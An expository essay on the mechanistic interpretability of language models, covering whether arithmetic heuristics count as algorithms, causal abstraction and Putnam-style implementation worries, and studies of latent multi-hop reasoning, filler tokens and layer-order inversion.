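Larger models make errors that fit this account. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Some errors came from lining up the numbers incorrectly. Others came from carrying when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10. Together, these two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

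The concentration of errors around column totals of 9 and 10 suggests that the models estimate whether to carry. A program that used the school method but dropped carries at random would fail as often on a total of 17 as on a total of 10. But Bie and colleagues looked only at answers, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Some errors also reflected how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5, which splits numbers into groups of three digits, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

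Transformers can learn to represent carries explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model, trained only on multiplication, that learns to do this when its training examples have a space before each digit of the answer. The model uses the position of each space to represent the carry into the next digit. The paper suggests that large language models rely on heuristics because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

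Such circuits can also be reused. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm and copied its weights into a larger model. After further training, mostly on subtraction, the larger model used the addition circuits for both operations.

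## Whether a collection of heuristics counts as an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, and so with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". This is puzzling, because we can write down what such a network does as a procedure:

1. Check which rules apply to the two numbers.
2. For each rule that applies, add its weight to the score of every answer it favors.
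3. Print the answer with the highest score.

A person could follow these instructions by hand, and they always produce an answer. That makes them an algorithm by the usual definition, so "heuristics, not an algorithm" can't just mean that the network follows no procedure. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the heuristics with the column addition children learn. To make this contrast precise, we have to say what column addition has that a vote among partial rules lacks.

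### A vote that is always right

Accuracy doesn't distinguish a collection of heuristics from an algorithm, at least for short sums. The partial-rules program for numbers from 0 to 999 needed three kinds of rule, but two are enough if the ranges are narrower. We can divide the numbers into 200 blocks of five and write a range rule for every pair of blocks. In 347 + 285, the first number is in the block 345–349 and the second is in 285–289, so the sum lies between 630 and 638. By a last-digit rule, it also ends in 2. If each rule gives one vote to every number it allows, 632 gets two votes and every other number gets at most one.

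The vote is provably right for all million sums. If the two blocks start at *m* and *n*, the sum lies between *m* + *n* and *m* + *n* + 8. These nine consecutive numbers all end in different digits, so exactly one of them has the right last digit.

The program fails on sums outside this domain. No range rule applies to 1,347 + 285. The last-digit rule still works, but it gives one vote to every number ending in 2, so it can't single out 1,632. To handle numbers up to 9,999, the program would need 4 million range rules instead of 40,000.

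### Five possible differences

The table compares this voting program with column addition and a lookup table.

| | Column addition | Lookup table | Voting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sums it covers | Any length | 0 to 999 only | 0 to 999 only |
| Order of steps | Each column may need the carry from the one before | One step | Rules vote in any order |
| Reuse of parts | Each single-digit sum serves every column | Each entry serves one sum | Each range rule serves 25 sums, each last-digit rule 10,000 |
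| Stored items for three-digit numbers | 100 | 1,000,000 | 40,100 |
| Stored items for four-digit numbers | 100 | 100,000,000 | 4,000,100 |
| Proof that it is correct | One proof for all lengths | Check every entry | One proof for the whole domain |

No physical device covers every whole number, so limited coverage doesn't rule out an algorithm. A pocket calculator with eight digits fails on longer numbers, and we would still say that it adds by columns. The relevant difference is how a device would have to change to handle longer numbers. For each extra digit, the calculator needs one more copy of a part it already has, while the voting program needs about a hundred times as many rules. The lookup table grows just as fast as the voting program, though it is about 25 times bigger at any length.

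A fixed order of steps is a poor test of whether something is an algorithm. The algorithm for checking whether a number is divisible by 9, for example, is to add its digits in any order and see whether the total is divisible by 9. The heuristics in real models are also partly ordered, since some neurons supply information that later layers use.

The rules in the voting program can be reused, unlike the entries in the lookup table. A network that learned a last-digit rule from a few hundred sums could apply it to thousands it had never seen, while each table entry covers only one sum.

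A test based on description length should count what the machine has to store, not how briefly we can describe it. One sentence can describe all 40,000 range rules: the sum of a number from the block starting at *m* and a number from the block starting at *n* lies between *m* + *n* and *m* + *n* + 8. One sentence can describe the table too, but anyone using either sentence must already know how to add.

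The last difference is that the ideal voting program has a proof of correctness, while the collections of heuristics that researchers have found do not. Nobody has proved that Llama 3 8B adds correctly. It sometimes adds incorrectly, and its heuristic neurons can miss cases they should cover.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

These comparisons assume that we know which procedure a machine follows. For a neural network, somebody has to show that its activations correspond to the variables of a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an account of what this requires. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables that continues to hold when we intervene:

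τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, and *i* is a change we make inside the network. The function ω gives the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation means that changing the network, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that.

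Their main example is a task psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A simple algorithm uses one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second pair, then compares them. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons receive the numbers *x* and *y*, which represent the two objects in the first pair. One neuron computes max(0, *x* − *y*) and the other max(0, *y* − *x*), so their values are equal exactly when the objects match. Together, the two neurons represent the algorithm's first variable.

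Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is yes. If we patch in these two neurons' activations from a run in which the first pair differed, the algorithm's answer changes to no. The mapping holds if the network gives the same answer as the algorithm after every such swap.

The same test can distinguish the voting program from column addition, although they give identical answers to every sum up to 999 + 999. We map the last-digit vote to the digit that column addition writes in the units column. While both programs work on 347 + 285, we replace this digit in each with the one from 344 + 285, which is 9. Column addition now gives 639, because the carry is unchanged. The voting program has no winner, because no number between 630 and 638 ends in 9. Under this mapping, the voting program doesn't implement column addition.

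The network implements the voting algorithm. Causal abstraction can therefore help show which algorithm a network uses, but it doesn't distinguish algorithms from mere heuristics.

### Does a rock run every program?

This test is only as good as the mapping, and philosophers have worried for decades that a mapping is too easy to find. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves among a limited number of states by fixed rules. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

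With the right labels, a rock goes through the same sequence of states as a machine that alternates between A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so over seven minutes we can label its conditions in the odd-numbered minutes "A" and the others "B", which gives the sequence ABABABA. Different labels would match the rock to a different machine. John Searle argued along similar lines that, under the right interpretation, a wall runs the word processor WordStar.

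Chalmers replies that an implementation has to match more than one run of a program. A machine that adds 347 and 285 would also have added other numbers if someone had entered them, whereas Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers with a more modest claim, that over a limited period every open physical system reproduces the sequence of states an automaton goes through when running a program. But we can't learn from a record of one run how a network would handle a sum it hasn't been given, so to know how a model adds, we need Chalmers's stricter requirement.

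Chalmers also shows that this requirement isn't strict enough. Suppose a device records all its inputs and has a dial with many settings. It is in a different condition after every possible history of inputs, so we can label each condition with the state some other machine would have reached by then. Under this requirement, the device implements every automaton that has the same outputs. For example, if we attached a recorder and a dial to a device that always prints 0, it would implement a machine that tests whether a number is prime and then prints 0 either way.

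To guard against fake implementations, Chalmers describes computations by states that have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must behave correctly in every combination. In a fake, each part would have to record the condition of all the others. A fake with three parts would triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that such fakes remain logically possible, and suggests that a real implementation may also need a uniform mechanism behind each transition.

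The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes other restrictions. Peter Godfrey-Smith requires the physical states that share a label to be physically similar. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini require that we learn no more about the rest of the computation from the exact physical state than from its label. A rock warming in the sun fails their test, because we can tell from its temperature exactly which step it has reached, while the label "A" fits several steps.

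### The same problem in neural networks

Chalmers's requirement of separate parts is hard to apply to neural networks, which often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the matching task, researchers couldn't find separate groups of neurons for the algorithm's two variables. They found the variables only after rotating the activation space, that is, describing it with new combinations of the same neurons' values. A rotation is a modest change, but it raises the question of how complicated a mapping between network and algorithm may be.

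*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if there is no limit on the mapping between network and algorithm, almost any network that solves a task implements almost any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that suitable activations in any layer could produce any of the possible outputs, and that the algorithm's variables fit into the network. Because every layer preserves the input, a complicated enough mapping can calculate any variable from it and then supply activations that lead to the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network, and the preserved input has the same role as the recorder in Chalmers's example.

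Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, and then Kristi gives something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the model's answers agreed with the algorithm's predictions after essentially every swap, even in models that still had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear mappings, which include rotations, came close to perfect agreement only once a model had finished training.

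The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it. On the matching task, the flexible mappings never exceeded about 50% for one algorithm, probably because they weren't powerful enough. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly.

One response is to allow only linear mappings, as most researchers do. The proof then no longer applies, but the restriction is partly a guess about how networks store information, and some small networks use non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be, and recommend judging case by case.

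Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition, arguing that even a contrived mapping gives real control over the network. But in their view, the claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true without explaining anything. A good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. If a child uses the two variables to solve the matching task with shapes and faces, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down.

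This reply is the most useful because researchers can test it. They could fit a mapping between a model's activations and the steps of column addition on sums below 500, then apply it unchanged to larger sums. A mapping that did the adding itself would probably fail. The new inputs must differ in kind from those used for fitting, because the flexible mappings also worked on new sentences with familiar names.

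### Representation and table lookup

Calling something an algorithm is appealing partly because it rules out a lookup table. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that showing that the model uses representations also rules one out. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if (1) it carries information about the feature, (2) the system can use that information, (3) using it enables behavior that survives small changes in conditions, and (4) the state itself helps to cause that behavior.

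A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12, so Yetman looks for success on inputs that a model hasn't seen. When researchers removed a quarter of the possible games from an Othello model's training data, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, compared with 99.99% at best with the full data. In another experiment, a language model saw 60 numerical color codes with their names and then had to name colors from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. When the researchers reassigned the codes so that none had its usual name but the colors kept their relative positions, the model scored 36%. With randomly assigned codes it scored 13%, so it was probably using the structure of the color space.

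Yetman warns that success on new inputs doesn't prove that a system uses a representation. A driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a map, or may instead have tried every road or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn". The rule might work from anywhere in one city and fail in another. Yetman therefore thinks that whether a heuristic supports robust behavior depends on the task and the environment.

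By these conditions, the voting program has representations, at least for sums within its domain. Its last-digit state carries information about the sum, and changing that state changes the answer in the way we would expect from its content. The program is a finite machine that seems to meet all four conditions, though Yetman sometimes writes as if the only options were finite-state machines without representations and more powerful machines with them.

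The Othello model may be a real example of the same combination. Yetman points to interventions showing that its internal record of the board affects its moves, while Nikankin and colleagues cite a study that found it uses many heuristics. Both can be true, since the board record could supply the information the heuristics need, and they only have to handle a board of one size.

### Two conclusions from the same evidence

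Heuristics don't generalize to numbers outside the range their rules cover, and some people conclude from the arithmetic studies that heuristics therefore fall short of reasoning. Failure to generalize is a less convincing explanation of the mistakes that Llama 3 8B makes within its range, because the voting program shows that partial rules can be perfect there. Llama's rules are imprecise, which is a separate problem from their limited range. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that the school method depends on separating a number into digits, so models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

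The other conclusion is that reasoning may simply consist of many well-coordinated heuristics. Someone seems to be reasoning if they reject 642 as the answer to 347 + 285 because even 350 + 290 is only 640, and reject 635 because the sum must end in 2. The voting program uses the same two kinds of fact, but its vote would often end in a tie if its ranges covered 19 numbers instead of nine. Anyone who defends this view therefore has to show that the heuristics are well coordinated, not just that there are many of them.

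These conclusions are compatible because the first is about how far a method extends and the second about what happens within its limits. The voting program meets the algorithmic criterion if general rules that combine to give exact answers are enough, but not if the method must work for numbers of any length.

Which version to use depends on what we want to know. To predict whether a model will handle longer sums, we should ask how much it would have to add to its rules. To rule out stored answers, we only need to show that the model uses the same parts for many different inputs. Where errors are dangerous, the exactness that Lawrence and Maasch demand matters more than whether the method resembles the one taught in school. Engineers who want to correct a model's errors need a mapping that still holds on new inputs.

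The order of steps matters a great deal when one step needs the result of another, though it hardly matters for short sums. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person first has to identify the state. A collection of rules that all contributed to the answer at once, with no intermediate result, could produce "Austin" only if some of them linked Dallas directly to Austin.

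## Answering multi-step questions without writing out the steps

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may answer Austin. This counts as reasoning under the mechanistic criterion only if an internal state representing Texas helped cause the answer. Researchers call an unstated intermediate answer like Texas a bridge entity. Finding the bridge entity internally is an example of latent reasoning, which means inference in a model's activations without written steps.

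Questions like this are the main test of the mechanistic criterion because researchers know in advance what the intermediate step should be. They can look for a representation of Texas inside the model, whereas with addition they first had to find out whether the model used carries, ranges or positions on a circle.

### Chains of facts

We can write a fact as a relation applied to an entity, as in capital(Texas) = Austin. A multi-hop question chains several relations together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, define a question with *k* hops this way:

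*e*ᵢ₊₁ = *r*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ), for *i* = 0, 1, …, *k* − 1

Here *e*₀ is the entity named in the question, *eₖ* is the answer, and every entity in between is a bridge. The Dallas question has two hops. The relation *r*₀, "state containing", leads from Dallas to Texas, and *r*₁, "capital of", leads from Texas to Austin.

The definition doesn't require a model to apply the relations one at a time. A model could store "capital of the state containing" as a single relation and remember its value for Dallas. We can tell the two apart by intervening inside the model. If the model goes through Texas, replacing Texas with California should make it answer *r*₁(California), which is Sacramento. In general, replacing a bridge should change the answer to whatever the remaining relations give for the replacement. The answer wouldn't change this way if the model used a stored link from Dallas to Austin.

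### How a model can skip the bridge

Suppose we ask a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and her name must appear near "United States" in many documents, so a model could answer correctly without using the year. It could also ignore her and guess a country that often hosts the Olympics.

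The example comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), who tried to exclude both possibilities. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and kept a question only if the entity it named and the answer never appeared in the same document. To catch guesses, they also asked each model a version that referred to the year "the person" was born, without the name, and dropped the question for that model if it still answered correctly. They also dropped cases in which a model wrote out the birth year before answering.

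One study tested 41 models and counted only questions for which a model gave both facts correctly when asked about them separately. When answering immediately, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the facts correctly 8.4% of the time and GPT-4o 7.6%. GPT-4o succeeded 92.8% of the time when it could write out the steps. On a similar set of questions without these controls, the models' average score for immediate answers was about three times as high, so a test that lacks such controls can badly overstate this ability.

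The low overall scores are a little misleading because they mostly reflect questions whose bridge is a year. Claude got 6.7% of these right and GPT-4o 5.7%, compared with 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge was a country. The search removed most questions with other kinds of bridge, so 6,975 of the remaining 7,232 have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. A different mix of questions would have produced very different overall scores. The country scores are based on few questions, but they are hard to attribute to the shortcuts that the filters removed. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because facts about countries often appear together in training data.

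The search of public documents only approximated a search of each model's training data. For one model, OLMo 7B, the researchers had all the training text in order and could be certain that the named entity and the answer had never appeared together. Among 110 questions for which OLMo learned both facts, it answered 13 correctly at some point in its training. In 12 of these 13 cases, it learned the separate facts before it began to answer the combined question. The successes are few, but we would expect this order if the model was combining the facts.

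### Made-up facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up facts that models hadn't seen together, rather than searching for real ones. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on these facts, which were about fictional characters. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included two-hop questions and answers about 450 other sets of facts, so that the models could learn the task. The models then had to say, without writing out the steps, where Russ's spouse was born.

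The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and answered multi-step questions well when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance.

In another experiment, only the first fact was fictional. Llama 3 8B learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language was Scala, and was then asked, for example, to name the creator of her favorite language, Martin Odersky, a fact from its original training. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered correctly about 20% of the time. It could recall the second fact in only about 65% of cases, so it combined the two facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could have. Because no document had linked this fictional woman to Odersky, this is probably the best behavioral evidence that a model can combine facts it learned separately.

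It's unclear why the models failed when both facts were fictional. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge has to serve as both an output and an input. A model learns to produce "Hay" when it learns about Russ's marriage, and to respond to "Hay" when it learns about Hay's birthplace. The internal state that makes it write "Hay" may not help it look up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down would solve the problem, because the written word becomes an input on the next pass. But the Scala result shows that a newly learned output can sometimes serve as an input, and Balesni and colleagues don't explain why the two experiments had different results.

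The models also had some success when both fictional facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model trained on a document that mentions both Russ and Showing may learn a direct link between them.

### Later models and filler tokens

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024, and some later ones do much better. One question in a test from January 2026 asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He was 86, so the answer is radon. A question with three hops uses the age at which Alexander Pushkin died to pick out a US state by the order in which the states joined the union, and asks for that state's flower. Pushkin was 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. The models had to give the answer immediately, with no other text. These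 are the percentages they got right:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%, so GPT-4's result on three-hop questions is no better than guessing. With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so progress wasn't steady.

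The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were obtained with filler tokens, which are meaningless text between the question and the answer. Here the filler was the numbers from 1 to 300. On two-hop questions, it raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. On three-hop questions, it raised Gemini's score from 18% to 34%. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) also cites the three-hop result.

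Counting to 300 can help a language model name a flower. A transformer computes activations for every token in every layer, so each extra token lets it do more computation on the question. Filler tokens make the computation wider but not deeper, because they pass through the same number of layers as any other token.

These scores are somewhat uncertain, partly because users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. The tester began each answer on the model's behalf and marked it wrong if any reasoning came back, but still estimated a little under a 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning had significantly inflated the scores. The questions also came from a fairly small set of templates, and the scores depended heavily on the choice of facts. With better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two hops rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

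Chaining facts together may be less of an obstacle than recalling them. When the prompt contained tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Matching entries in a table is easier than recalling who won a prize in a given year, but the model still had to use one result to find the next.

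Brauer and colleagues found smaller gains from filler in open-weight models. One of their questions was to name the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana ("h", from Chandigarh). Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 61% to 70%, and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. Rows of dots worked about as well as counting. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since a model can't process a question before it appears.

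### Looking for the bridge inside a model

The shortcut controls make it likely that some correct answers depend on a bridge, but researchers have to look in the activations to find out whether the bridge is there. An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), tested each hop separately in three Llama 2 models. One of its prompts asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

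For the first hop, they took the activations at the end of the song's title and used the logit lens to calculate which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "singer" to "plagiarist". If the model works out who the singer is, "Stevie" should be more probable with the original wording than with the altered wording. When they changed the song, this was true at the best layer in 71% of comparisons for the smallest model and 78% for the largest. Chance would be 50%.

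For the second hop, they nudged the activations in the direction that made "Stevie" more probable and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it made for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, so the second hop, unlike the first, did not improve with model size.

These percentages count only the direction of a change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Both tests succeeded together for at most 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. But 0.71 × 0.64 is about 0.45, so we would expect roughly this result if success on one hop were independent of success on the other. The evidence was much stronger for a few types of question, such as those asking for the national anthem of the country led by a certain president.

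In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked at where in the network each hop takes place. They used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", whose bridge is John Lennon and whose answer is Yoko Ono. They first removed questions that a model could answer without the word "Imagine" or without "the performer of". Then they used a method called Patchscopes, in which they copy an activation into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. If the model then writes about John Lennon, they conclude that the activation carried information about him.

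Here are their results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. In both groups of questions, the model knew that John Lennon (or whoever the bridge was) was the answer to the first hop, and in the second group it also knew the second fact:

| | Bridge found at "Imagine" | Average first layer | Answer found at the end of the prompt | Average first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it got right | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
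| Questions it got wrong | 46% | 11.9 | 40% | 17.2 |

The bridge typically appeared before the answer, and it appeared later when the model answered incorrectly. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes finds the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact it needs for the second hop. To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer back to an earlier one in the same prompt, which gave the model another chance to use it. Depending on the model and the position, between 32% and 66% of wrong answers became correct for at least one choice of layers.

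That is an upper limit on what the repair can do, because the researchers had to try many combinations of an earlier and a later layer to find one that worked. A model with 32 layers allows nearly 500. A useful comparison would be how often the same search makes the model produce a particular wrong answer.

Balesni and colleagues also have evidence that late bridges aren't the whole problem. They stored the first of their fictional facts in the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second in later layers, and the model still couldn't combine them. Even without this change, facts scattered at random across layers would be in the right order about half the time, so the model should have answered about half the questions correctly if order were the only obstacle.

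### Changing Texas to California

Biran and colleagues found the bridge for fewer than half of the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. It could still have been present for the rest, because a decoding method can miss information in an unfamiliar form. Even when decoding finds the bridge, it shows only that the information is available, as probing does. A model could represent John Lennon whenever it processes "Imagine" without using that representation to answer the question.

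Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin in the model's computation. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

If replacing a model's Texas features with California features changes its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", that is the result the mechanistic criterion requires. It is much stronger evidence than a change to some other answer. Damaging an important part of the network could easily stop the model from saying "Austin", but replacing features would hardly ever make it say "Sacramento" unless those features represented the state and later layers applied "capital of" to them.

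A successful swap doesn't show that the bridge is the model's only route to the answer. According to Balesni and colleagues' summary, Anthropic found shortcut circuits alongside the two-hop ones in the same model. The Texas features and a direct link from Dallas to Austin can both add to the score for "Austin" at the same time. We also can't infer from one well-studied question how often models work this way.

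Brauer and colleagues' experiments with filler show that decoding and swapping can give very different results. They decoded the intermediate values from the activations at the filler tokens 82% to 94% of the time, without any training on labeled examples but with the help of a language model that chose among the most likely candidates. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two remembered numbers and got the sum wrong, both numbers could typically be decoded but the sum could not, so the model had apparently recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

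To test whether the activations at the filler tokens affect the answer, they used pairs of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and the same question about someone else. They copied these activations from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place among the model's candidates to about 11th, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. On linked equations, where the model had to calculate the intermediate value instead of remembering it, the rate was 6%.

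The filler activations influence the answer but rarely determine it. One likely reason is that the model could still read the original question and redo some of the work. Someone who had seen only the decoding results might have concluded that the whole calculation took place in the filler.

### Several bridges at once

A model can consider several intermediate answers at once. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) found that when Llama 2 13B is asked for the first letter of the color of a banana, its middle layers activate several colors, including yellow, brown and green. The corresponding letters become active later, in much the same order of strength.

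They described this with a simple equation:

*A*₂ = *Q*₂ × *A*₁

Here *A*₁ lists how active each possible bridge is in a middle layer, and *A*₂ lists how active each possible answer is at the end. The matrix *Q*₂ depends only on the second relation, such as "first letter of". In tests on questions about celebrities' countries of birth, the bridges in the later part of the network predicted more than half of the variation in the final answers on average. For questions about the country's telephone code, they predicted 86%.

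A person may reason like this too. Suppose we are fairly sure that somebody was born in France but think it might have been Belgium. If asked for the capital of their country of birth, we should answer Paris, with some doubt. If asked for its currency, we can be certain that it is the euro without deciding between the two countries. A model that gives some weight to several possible bridges can therefore answer correctly without settling on one.

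The celebrity questions came from a larger collection. Yang and colleagues later found that about 85% of the questions in it name a person who appears together with the answer in at least one document of a public training corpus. A model could therefore have learned to link the celebrity to the country and to the telephone code separately, and the activity of the two would still rise and fall together. Shalev and colleagues tried the same questions on 100 fictional people, whose countries and codes the model couldn't have learned, and the matrix fitted to real celebrities still predicted the answers. That makes independent memories an unlikely explanation. But they didn't change the activity of any country to see whether the codes changed with it, and they accept that they haven't tested causation directly.

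If such a test succeeded, parallel bridges would meet the mechanistic criterion, since nothing in it requires a single candidate for each step.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research, describe latent reasoning as something like a chain of thought spread over a model's layers. Early layers find the bridge and later ones use it. One of the clearest cases in the survey is a small transformer trained to find paths through tree diagrams, which works backward from the goal and climbs one level of the tree per layer.This view predicts an order. In a question with four hops, the first bridge should appear before the second, and the final answer should appear last. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with questions of up to four hops. They chose questions that a model answered correctly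 and whose separate facts it also knew, and used Patchscopes to find the first layer in which each entity appeared. They looked for the first bridge at the end of the name in the question, and for the answer at the end of the question. These are the average layers for Llama 3 8B:

| Hops | First bridge | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In questions with two hops, the bridge entity usually appears before the answer, as expected. With four hops, the answer appears more than a layer before the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. The inversion occurs in many questions. Among those for which they could find both entities, the answer came first in 37% with two hops, 46% with three and 70% with four.

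If this is right, a strict hop-by-hop account must be wrong for many of these questions. Activations in layer 6 can't affect those in layer 4, so a bridge that first forms in layer 6 can't have produced an answer already present in layer 4.

The entity may not have been present that early. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes can produce more or less random text from early layers. If this text happens to mention the country or city they are looking for, as it may when the place is a common one, the entity seems to appear too early. They repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least related to the question. The inversion remained, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 or 0.78, depending on how they chose the outputs. The 37% rate for two-hop questions is also suspicious, because the averages for those questions show no inversion.

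Patchscopes has another drawback as a way to find the layer at which a model completes a step. After the researchers copy an activation into the new prompt, the model keeps computing and may derive something that the activation didn't yet contain. For example, an early activation that amounts to "performer of Imagine" could make the model write "John Lennon". In some cases, then, an answer that Patchscopes finds in layer 4 may be one that the model derived only after the activation was copied.

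GPT-J didn't show the same reversal on average. On four-hop questions, its first bridge appeared at layer 5.37 on average and the final answer at layer 9.47. These averages are rough because it answered only 42 of the four-hop questions correctly. Still, the most dramatic result comes from one model of modest size, and Liu and colleagues say they don't claim it holds for models of every size.

### Recall first, select later

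Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with what they call a recall-and-extract account. In the early layers, the feed-forward networks recall many facts related to the words so far, including facts that belong to later hops. In deeper layers, attention picks out the ones that bear on the answer. The final prediction is then a sum over different routes:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

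A model can answer a multi-step question by finding each intermediate entity, or bridge, in turn, or by going directly from the question to the answer. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country of citizenship of the spouse of the author of a famous English novel. London is a good guess even before we know who the author or spouse is. Liu and colleagues compare such early recall to intuition.

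This account, which sums over all possible routes, covers several earlier findings. With two hops, the route through the bridge is usually the strongest, so researchers see the bridge before the answer. When a model answers correctly without knowing one of the separate facts, it has relied on the direct route. Copying a late activation back to an early layer, as Biran and colleagues did, strengthens early recall. But the account fits these findings almost too easily. It would be more informative if it predicted which route a model would take for a given question.

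If early recall of the answer influences the model's choice, damaging the early activations at the end of the question should lower the probability of the right answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by running each question normally, running it again with random noise added to the name in the question, and then copying single activations from the noisy run into the normal one. In GPT-J, damage to the early layers at the end of the question lowered the probability more than damage at the name did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, it lowered the probability much less than damage at the name did.

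In Llama 3, the answer appears before the first bridge on average, but the model's early activations at the end of the question matter little. They matter more in GPT-J, where the answer does not appear before the first bridge on average. The early answer in Llama 3 may therefore be mostly a side effect, and the final answer may depend on something else. Noise also damages everything an activation carries, so even in GPT-J we can't tell whether the harm came from losing the recalled answer.

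### Does the order matter?

The mechanistic criterion doesn't require a particular order, so a model that recalls facts out of order could still satisfy it. For example, a person might think of Austin on hearing "Dallas", then remember that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and only then reply. If remembering a different state would have changed the reply, the reply depended on Texas even though Austin came to mind first.

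If the model would have said "Austin" whatever state it represented, its representation of Texas was a by-product and the model fails the criterion on that question. Patchscopes can give the same result whether or not the model used that representation, so layer-order inversion can't show whether the model meets the criterion. The inversion is evidence against the claim that models always work through the hops in sequence. That matters more for the algorithmic criterion, at least for versions that require a step-by-step procedure.

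Researchers could settle this by taking the four-hop questions in which the answer appears early and swapping the bridges, as Anthropic did with Texas. Replacing the second bridge should change the third bridge and the answer to match, but not the first bridge. Liu and colleagues added noise but didn't try such replacements. The experiment is difficult because researchers must make each replacement at the right positions and layers, and a failed swap may only mean that they missed a copy of the original bridge.

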